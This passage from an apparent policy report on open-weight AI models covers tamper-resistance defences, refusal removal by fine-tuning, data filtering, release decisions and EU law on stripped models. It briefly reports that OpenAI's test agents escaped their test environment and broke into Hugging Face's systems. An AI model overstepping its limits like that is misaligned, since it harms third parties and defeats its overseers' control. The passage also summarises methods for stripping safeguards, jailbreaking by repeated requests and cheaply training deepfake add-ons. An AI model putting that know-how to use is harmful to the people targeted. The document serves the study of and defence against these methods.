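A perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting scores (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR scores (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09, because general ability fell almost as much as biology did. A model in that state is of little use to a criminal, but it is also unusable for a bank or a school, which would choose a different model. The concept-erasure methods that best protected image generators had a milder form of the same problem.

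A version of TAR designed to preserve refusals also lowered general performance. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama 3 model trained this way scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of the loss came from not answering in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

### Do the newer defences last?

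Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and tried up to 40 configurations of each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To exclude attacks that broke the model, they counted only those that lowered its score on the general test by no more than 10%. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74.

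University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a press release about the study, calls the 21 models some of the most popular available. That description is slightly overstated, since none had more than 8 billion parameters and five were research versions with added defences. However, smaller tests on two bigger models suggest that size does not protect a model from harmful fine-tuning. After such fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in their families.

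The five research versions provide some of the evidence on refusals that Che and colleagues lacked. Two of them used circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, which Che and colleagues call the state of the art in jailbreak-resistant open-weight models. Neither method noticeably reduced how harmful the model became after tampering. Of the five, only TAR and a variant of circuit breaking helped at all. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, and the circuit-breaking variant helped only when the fine-tuning data was harmless. So for models trained to refuse, even the best available resistance to prompts did little against someone with the weights.

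Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence both withstood all the attacks and left the model useful. On the Llama models, two of the defences cut the general score from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the tampered models still gave harmful answers.

Why do these defences keep failing when their developers report good results? Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that the developer has to commit to a defence before release, while the attacker can study the weights and then decide how long to train. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each was built around a limited picture of the attacker. Many of them, including TAR, train the model to minimise something like

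ordinary training loss + λ × R(θ′)

where θ′ stands for the weights after a short simulated attack, R measures how far that attack has succeeded, and λ sets how much this matters. (In some versions, R instead rewards the model for becoming useless once someone attacks it.) If the simulation lasts for one step or a few dozen, the developer has optimised the model for that long and no longer. Nothing in the formula controls what happens later.

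Zloczower and colleagues tested this by applying six defences to four models and fine-tuning each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defences made almost no difference to the final result on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528.

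All 72 runs showed an increase, but its size varied, and the smallest was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, at or below 0.069 throughout, although the defended model began with a general score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. In some other runs, the attacker got a more harmful model that was also noticeably less capable. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between the defences may not mean much.

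The number of steps a defence survives also depends on who runs the test. According to Hossain and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers have confirmed at most several hundred. Zloczower and colleagues summarise an earlier re-test of TAR and representation noising that overturned some of the original conclusions just by changing things such as the random seed or the training software.

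Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. That seems the right standard, but most of these defences don't meet it either, because someone who has already set up a training run can usually let it continue for another few hours at little cost.

Resistance to tampering doesn't guarantee resistance to prompts either. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried simple, well-known attacks that needed no fine-tuning on models that developers had hardened against harmful fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences rested on the assumption that an attacker would have to teach the model something new, but much of the harmful knowledge was already there. For models hardened in this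 way, the upper limit from fine-tuning tests may therefore be too low.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If the problem is that the model still knows the answer, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, after removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. They flagged documents with a simple keyword list. In one version, a small AI classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, and filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

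The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, which O'Brien and colleagues report is more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. Filtering didn't lower the models' scores on unrelated subjects. The filtered models were also about as good as models with circuit breaking at resisting prompts meant to draw out the knowledge, though each approach did better on some tests. One would expect a model to resist both fine-tuning and prompts if the knowledge really is missing.

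Even 10,000 steps takes little computing, since the attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but think finding good training material would be harder. The research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge. A group with its own biologists could probably assemble something better, but a fraudster or an angry teenager could not.

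Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered biology questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. An agent that can search the web might therefore find what its training left out. The user could often have found the same page, though, so the model would add less than one that already knew the subject.

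Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Facts about a particular virus come from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular set of facts. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts afterwards. A developer who has removed virology documents from the training data will still need refusals to stop the model from writing a threatening letter.

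However, according to Casper and colleagues, a form of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, a much more capable model, in OpenAI's worst-case tests. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filtering, but this is hard to check because model cards often omit how much data a developer removed. Size may also matter, because a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they got half the questions right on a standard biology test, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions and similar tests. Filtering is also harder to apply to subjects such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

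### When nobody meant to remove anything

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can accidentally remove some of its refusals, and how many it removes depends on the task and the model. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave many more harmful answers after they fine-tuned it to summarise text or write database queries. Fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems, their closest test to the algebra lessons mentioned at the start, raised its rate of harmful answers only from 1.5% to 3.3%. Gemma's rate never rose above 2.9% after training on any of the same three tasks.

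Shallow refusals partly explain these accidents. Llama had learned to begin helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. Training therefore made large changes to how replies began, which is also where the refusals were. After ten steps of training on summaries, the model gave harmful answers 22.1% of the time, and hundreds more steps raised that rate only slightly.

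If this explanation is right, making smaller training adjustments at the start should prevent much of the loss. Qi and colleagues found that it did when they increased the size of the adjustments gradually over the first ten steps. Harmful answers rose only to 3.8% after training on summaries and to 3.3% after training on database queries, and the model learned both tasks just as well. The precaution did not help when the model was trained on harmful examples, after which it still gave harmful answers 89.4% of the time.

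A stricter method, which keeps the first five tokens of each reply close to what the original model would have written, did protect against harmful examples, and the rate of harmful answers rose only to 4.6%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose this method on its customers, but someone with their own copy of the weights could fine-tune without it.

When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data, it averaged 0.35 on their harmfulness scale, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Both scores are close to worst cases because the team searched for the settings that did the most damage. A company that fine-tunes once with ordinary settings might weaken the model's safeguards much less, or not at all.

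Some defences that fail against determined attackers may still help when a model is accidentally trained on harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, which is roughly what could happen if a company trained on customer chats without checking them all. A defence called Booster, tuned for that attack, cut the resulting harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but cut that of one of the Llama models only from 0.56 to 0.41.

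Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking stop working. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this makes circuit breaking very easy to attack, since anyone can download harmless text. Circuit breaking is an exception to the pattern that models that resist prompts also survive harmless fine-tuning, so a developer can't rely on that pattern without testing for it.

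Accidental losses can add up because people often fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests at release, and each careless round of fine-tuning removes a quarter of the remaining refusals. The model would refuse about 71% after one round, 53% after two and 40% after three, even though nobody had tried to uncensor it. The third person to fine-tune it might still describe the result as based on a safety-trained model.

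## How should developers and hosting platforms decide on a release?

A developer with a finished model must decide whether to publish the weights and which safeguards to include. Somebody will remove the safeguards and share the result, so the decision to publish should depend on what the model can do without them. A high refusal score is almost no help in making that decision. Developers should choose safeguards based on how people will use the unmodified model, because most users will never change it, and the refusal score is useful evidence for that choice.

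### Two models and two decisions

The developer of a 4-billion-parameter chat model for phones might remove the refusals from a private copy and find that it contains less knowledge of biology and hacking than models people have been downloading for a year. Publishing the model would then give a criminal nothing new, so the developer can go ahead. Most of the remaining work is choosing the safeguards. Small apps will run the model without a filter, companies will fine-tune it on their own documents, and some users will be children or people in distress. The developer should check how the model responds to someone who mentions suicide and whether its refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. The refusals should also be narrow enough that novelists don't go looking for an uncensored copy.

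Suppose a much larger model could, with its refusals removed, almost guide a novice through making a known pathogen. With its refusals intact, it declines 99.9% of harmful requests. That figure matters a great deal if the weights stay on the developer's own servers, but it is irrelevant to whether to publish them, because someone would probably release an uncensored copy within days. The developer could remove the relevant documents from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test, or keep the weights private.

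The two decisions overlap. A companion model that encourages suicidal users does harm even if nobody tampers with it, so nobody should publish it in that state, even if it could give little help with weapons. More training can correct that fault before release, but refusals can't make a dangerous ability safe to publish.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply much the same rule in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which makes the GLM models. The framework sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are fit for full release, but only if the risk is also acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". Yellow-zone models should have a restricted or gradual release, and red-zone models should not be released. Anyone with the weights can bypass guard models,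 but Tse and colleagues still recommend them because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give app builders a starting point.

The framework is less helpful for deciding where one zone ends and the next begins. It relies on a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's abilities, the people who might misuse them and the setting against society's capacity to cope, so two developers could follow it faithfully and put the same model in different zones.

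### How dangerous could someone make gpt-oss?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. It assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing.

The researchers trained the model in two ways. The first only removed refusals, which brought the refusal rate close to zero and left general ability largely intact. The second was also meant to add skill. They trained the model to solve biology problems with a web browser, and trained it in hacking using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

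OpenAI compared the biology results of its modified gpt-oss with those of three open-weight models that people could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a private version of o3 that didn't refuse. One test asked for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the modified version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

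The extra training did little to improve hacking performance. The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and no version did better than o3. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, but wouldn't advance it much. This finding contributed to the decision to release the model, along with considerations such as who might misuse it and how. The comparison was cautious in that the rival open models got no extra training, so they probably looked weaker than an attacker could make them. It was less cautious about gpt-oss itself, because OpenAI didn't try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out of the training data, as a well-funded attacker might.

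The hacking result may not hold for other models. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so someone else could in principle have done the same, though few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computers. A developer who tests a model only with its refusals removed would miss the risk that further fine-tuning could make it better at hacking.

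### Who else tests stripped models?

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, its first open-weight models. It fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, on subjects including sabotage by the model and self-harm. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had tested them.

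Outsiders can't easily judge how close the result was, because the company's essay gives no scores for the stripped copies. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) also found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs.

Even if the stripped model does well in testing, the unmodified one may not be ready for use. In Reflection's tests, agents running on Inkling 1T, evidently the larger model, often fell for a standard hostile message unless the prompt included a short policy against it. So Inkling may have been safe enough to publish and still have needed better protection for people who build agents with it.

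### Compared with what?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk, which is the extra risk a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists them: specify the threat, assess the existing risk, assess the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, ask how hard it would be to defend against, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that people who disagreed were often examining different parts of the problem.

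For GLM-5.3, the threat might be a criminal group that turns known software flaws into working attacks. Without this model, the group could remove Kimi K3's safeguards or try to jailbreak a closed model, and its targets would depend on installing patches promptly. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against Kimi K3's 32.2%, is evidence that it adds risk. Z.ai therefore couldn't have argued, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did, that its model added little to what people could already download. Defending against the added risk would mean patching faster, which many organisations find hard. The main uncertainty is whether the benchmark gap would carry over to attacks on a company with its own security staff.

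The answer also depends on which model the release is compared with. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up harmful requests. But nobody outside OpenAI could use that version. If o3's safeguards and account bans stopped even half of such attackers, the comparison would make publishing gpt-oss look safer than it was. Comparing it with other open-weight models avoids this problem, since nobody can withdraw those.

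Marginal risk can also stay small at every step while total risk grows. If each new model is 5% more capable than the best one already available, each developer can call the increase minor, yet after ten releases capability has risen by 63%. OpenAI warns about this and says developers should also consider absolute risk, which seems essential for a model near a dangerous threshold. A developer could set a fixed limit in advance. For example, it could refuse to release any model that gives a novice substantial help with a known pathogen, even if a rival has already released one.

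### How far behind are open models?

A common defence of open release is that closed models can already do the same things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and in simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. An earlier AISI report, using outside data, put the gap in general ability at four to eight months.

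The figures don't support that defence very well. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before equally capable ones become available without the same safeguards. Publishing an open model ends that period for its level of ability. Refusals hardly extend it, since AISI got past the few it met from DeepSeek V4-Pro by repeating the request.

AISI cautioned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the large advance that closed ones, including Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and in Anthropic's tests it built a complete Chrome exploit almost as often as Mythos Preview did. On that task, it was about four months behind. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%.

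A model's low price adds to its marginal risk, which ability scores don't measure. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of the DeepSeek model's lower skill.

The gap also varies with the test. Amazon (2026) published coding results for its own open-weight model, Ergo, and several others. On the public benchmark DeepSWE, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's private tasks, which no outside developer could have trained for, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. These tests measure ordinary programming, and Amazon chose the private ones, but they suggest that developers shouldn't judge how dangerous a model is from public benchmarks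 alone.

### Between closed and open

A developer with a model in the yellow zone has options besides publishing the weights or keeping them private. The main options differ in who can enforce them.

| Option | What it achieves | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access first | Lets the developer watch for misuse and gives defenders time | The developer | Protection ends when the developer publishes the weights |
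| Gated download | Slows impulsive users and records who took the official copy | The platform, on the developer's terms | Someone uploads an ungated copy |
| Guard model published with the weights | Gives app builders a ready-made filter | Whoever deploys the model | The deployer leaves it out |
| Licence that requires filters | Gives the developer a claim against companies that skip them | The developer, if necessary in court | Nobody can see what happens on private computers |

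GLM-5.3 shows what hosted access can achieve. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. He isn't neutral, because Concordia AI wrote the risk framework with Z.ai.

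Two weeks is very little time to fix software. Security researchers often give a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and users then need more time to install the repair. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, which may have influenced his warning, but the short delay does little to address the risk he described.

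Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence. Defenders would get hosted access first, then the ability to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, while vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in that stage, but its reasoning is sound because a provider can still cut off a customer who fine-tunes a model for harm. The proposal doesn't yet specify what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. Without such criteria, staging only delays the release, since nothing the developer learns along the way can stop it.

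Gated downloads give the developer less time to change its decision. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, suggests that only verified users might get the weights of some future models, and only for approved purposes. This works until one user leaks the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating online about a week later. For a model near a dangerous threshold, a developer should therefore treat a gated download to many people as publication. For the image generator FLUX.2, a gate has the more modest purpose of showing people the rules before they start, even though an ungated copy exists.

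FLUX.2's licence requires pictures to be filtered or reviewed. Black Forest Labs can realistically enforce this against a company that sells an app, because it can find the company, test the app with prompts and threaten legal action, but it can't enforce it against a hobbyist with a private copy. The licence therefore works best for the apps where filters do the most good. Tse and colleagues note that people who re-upload altered models don't reliably keep the original restrictions, so some app builders may never see the requirement. Others can choose a model whose licence doesn't require a filter, such as Inkling (Apache) or GLM-5.2 (MIT).

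### What can Hugging Face do?

After a developer publishes a model, the sites that distribute copies have more influence than the developer does. Some of the uncensored models that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face in November 2026 were openly advertised for cyberattacks, so either the site's rules allowed them or nobody had enforced the rules.

10a Labs suggests that the supply of uncensored models is most concentrated among the accounts that compress and re-upload them. Acting against the three busiest of these accounts would affect more copies than acting against the thousand or so accounts that make the originals.

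If Hugging Face removed every compressed uncensored copy from those three accounts, the effect on what people can find would probably be small. About 3,960 copies would remain for 3,471 originals, or more than one each on average. The losses would fall mainly on obscure models. One popular publisher's 192 originals have about 1,800 compressed copies by other people, or roughly nine each, so most of those models would remain available in compressed form. Other accounts could also replace the missing copies, since compressing a model takes little skill.

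Deleting whole accounts would also remove a lot of ordinary material, since one of the three accounts mostly publishes other models. If Hugging Face acts, removing particular files would be better.

Deleting models from Hugging Face wouldn't remove them from Ollama's separate library. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 30% use the Dolphin family of uncensored models, mainly because Ollama's library offers it by default. Removing Dolphin from that library would probably affect more casual users than deleting hundreds of rarely used files from Hugging Face, because app builders would have to find and install a model themselves.

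Platforms can also change what people see without deleting anything. Hugging Face could leave uncensored models out of its general listings, require a login to download them and label them clearly. It also has some influence over the software people use to run models at home, because the founding team of llama.cpp, which Ollama and LM Studio rely on, joined Hugging Face in February 2026 (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). The program could warn people when they load a model whose refusals have been removed. Because llama.cpp is open source, a determined user could delete the warning, but someone who had picked the model by accident would learn that its refusals were gone.

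### The case for leaving uncensored models up

Security staff have a good reason to want models that don't refuse their requests. In 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, Axios reports. This is a strong argument for open weights and narrower refusals, but a weaker one for uncensored copies, because Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone removing its safeguards.

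Researchers need stripped models to measure what a release makes possible. OpenAI didn't publish its modified gpt-oss, so an outside team must make its own version or download someone else's to check the results. Thinking Machines points out that people know how shallow trained refusals are only because researchers could study open weights. But competent research groups and competent criminals would both lose little if Hugging Face removed the ready-made copies, because they can strip a model themselves with the automated tool.

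If a hosting site deleted all uncensored models, it would mostly affect people who can't or won't run the filter-removal tool themselves, many of whom want adult roleplay or horror stories. Weidmann, the tool's developer, objects on principle to companies setting limits on such content. The site would be taking a side on whether companies should limit lawful fiction in order to inconvenience a small number of would-be criminals.

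A narrower policy seems more defensible. Platforms could remove models that their publishers advertise for attacks or fraud, and image models made to produce sexual pictures of children or of people who haven't consented. They could keep hosting general-purpose uncensored models but show them only to people who search for them. This would largely preserve a novelist's access while making the models harder to find for someone acting on impulse. Publishers might respond by rewriting their descriptions, so platforms would need to test some models as well as read the descriptions.

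### When an announcement cites only refusals

OpenAI criticises earlier open-weight releases, citing papers on Gemma and Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refused. Its own biology test shows how misleading that can be, since the released gpt-oss scored zero but a modified copy could beat the experts.

Refusal rates therefore do give false assurance when a developer uses them to justify publishing weights. But leaving them out would be a mistake, because the builder of a homework helper needs to know that Muse Glimmer refused most harmful requests about biological weapons in Reflection's tests, while DeepSeek V4 Flash didn't. Testing the models with their safeguards removed would hide that difference, because both would probably comply with nearly every request.

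A developer could avoid the problem by announcing results from the same tests on three versions of the model: as released, with the refusals removed, and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The results with the refusals removed help readers judge whether the developer was right to publish the model. App builders need the results for the released version, and companies that plan to customise the model need the results for the fine-tuned version.

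The announcement should also name the comparison models and the date of the tests, because the meaning of "no more dangerous than existing open models" changes as new models are released. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. The same claim was much more worrying a year later, when the existing models included GLM-5.3.

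## What does the law expect of safeguards that users can remove?

Lawmakers can judge an open-weight model only as its developer released it, or they can also hold the developer responsible for changes that other people will predictably make. Under the EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, developers have to account for easy ways around their safeguards, but not for ones that need significant technical work. The main American and British rules apply either to the biggest developers or to the people who make or share illegal pictures, so how easily a user could remove a filter seldom matters under them.

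### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places most of its duties on providers. A provider is roughly whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models.

Some open models are exempt from these duties. According to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the provider must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. None of these conditions concerns safeguards, so a model can qualify even if it never refuses a request.

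The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, even if anyone can download the weights.

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign it agree to use safeguards that hold up well enough under attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, and to take into account how they release the model. A signatory that publishes the weights of such a model therefore can't rely on refusals that a few dozen training examples would remove. This comes close to requiring signatories to test the model with its refusals removed before releasing it, but only for the largest models. A company that hasn't signed may try to comply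 in some other way.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The power to restrict access is much weaker once a model's weights are public.

### When does a person who changes a model become responsible for it?

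The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act doesn't settle who must comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines, which aren't binding but show how it will enforce the Act. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

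Removing refusals takes nowhere near that much. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider is about 2.4 × 10^23. Someone who removes the refusals by fine-tuning on 51 examples of 200 tokens each, repeated ten times, uses about 5 × 10^15 operations, roughly 50 million times less than the threshold. Editing refusals out of the weights without retraining would also fall far below it.

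Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that few modifications are likely to reach the threshold now, though the Commission expects more to do so in future. Uncensored copies are unlikely to be among them, since removing refusals has been taking less and less compute. Even a modifier who did reach the threshold would be responsible only for the modification and would have to document only that change.

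The threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that have in effect built a new model, but a poor way to identify dangerous changes. A bank that spends heavily on teaching a model about loans could become a provider, while someone who publishes a model that will answer anything does not.

### The ban on sexual deepfake generators

The EU dealt with one kind of harmful output directly, by banning "nudifier" apps. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission's original proposal to amend the AI Act, from November 2025, contained no such ban. EU governments added one to their negotiating position in March 2026, a few months after Grok users flooded X with sexualised pictures. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

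The binding text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. It does not cover cartoons or nude pictures of invented adults. It also does not cover written text, so it hardly affects language models.

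A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system that meets either of these tests:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the banned material.
2. The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

An app advertised for undressing people in photographs fails the first test whatever filters it has, while an ordinary image generator has to pass the second. An open-source licence is no defence, because the AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

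The regulation's recitals, which explain the rules and guide judges but aren't binding on their own, list safeguards a provider could use. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, and detecting abuse, but only the first two stay with the weights.

The recitals also set a somewhat lower standard than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Under the recitals, safeguards need only match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Black Forest Labs could probably argue that FLUX.2 meets the lower standard, since it did far better than other popular open-weight models in outside tests. The same result could hurt those rivals, because it shows that a developer of open weights can do much better.

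### Is deleting a filter a significant modification?

If a developer's only safeguard is a separate filter, whether it meets the law's expectations depends almost entirely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Neither the article nor the recitals specify how much modification is significant, but the recitals say that safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention that falls short of such modification. The last column of this table is therefore an interpretation.

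| How someone gets the banned output | What it takes | Significant modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model in a program that leaves out the filter | Choosing a different program | Almost certainly not |
| Switches off the filter in the developer's own code | A small edit | Probably not |
| Adds a ready-made file that supplies a face or sexual content | A download | Unclear |
| Trains such a file | About 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer | Unclear |
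| Restores nudity that the developer kept out of the training data | Many pictures, more computing and some skill | Probably |

The recitals name filters as an acceptable safeguard, and safeguards need only be reasonable for the particular system. But a filter that is adequate on a hosted service, where users can't reach it, can be inadequate in a downloadable model. Skipping the filter is also hard to call a significant modification, because almost any change would then seem to qualify. So a developer that releases an image model with only the kind of checker Stable Diffusion had in 2022 would be taking a serious legal risk.

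Ready-made add-ons are harder to classify because one person does the technical work and thousands of others only download the result. If courts count only the downloader's effort, a developer could break the law because of files that strangers upload after the model's release, but if they count the work of making the add-on, a developer could ignore the way people make most deepfakes. A sensible middle position would be to ask which add-ons the developer could expect at release. For FLUX.2, those would include add-ons for faces, which were already common for the earlier Flux models.

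The ban also requires safeguards that correct misuse people observe or report. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on the release strategy, and the recitals mention open-source releases as an example. So a developer presumably doesn't have to recall copies it can't reach. It could still fix the official version, warn app builders and ask hosting sites to take down copies made for abuse.

The ban is also harder to apply to older models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which stayed popular long after its release, had only the separate checker as a safeguard against nudity. The ban applies to placing a system on the market, which in EU law normally means supplying it there for the first time. The developer might argue that it did this in 2022, before the ban existed. Someone who puts the same model into a new app today would have a much weaker argument.

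### Who should answer for a stripped copy?

In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Köver (2026) writes that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a new system. That would be a sensible division of responsibility, but the text of the ban doesn't state it. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Someone who substantially modifies one becomes its provider, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that version. An uncensored image model is not usually a high-risk system under the Act.

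For other systems, Köver's conclusion depends on the general definition of a provider. That definition fits a company that removes a model's filter and sells the result as an app well, but it fits a hobbyist who uploads such a model for free less well, because the Act defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity. Giving something away can still be commercial, for example when a company does it to attract customers, but a hobbyist may not have a business.

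A hobbyist could also argue that the ban covers AI systems, and that under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A file of weights might therefore not be a system. The ban's recitals refer to open-source releases of systems, so lawmakers didn't mean to leave open releases out altogether. But it is easier to argue that the ban covers a release with working software than a file of weights alone.

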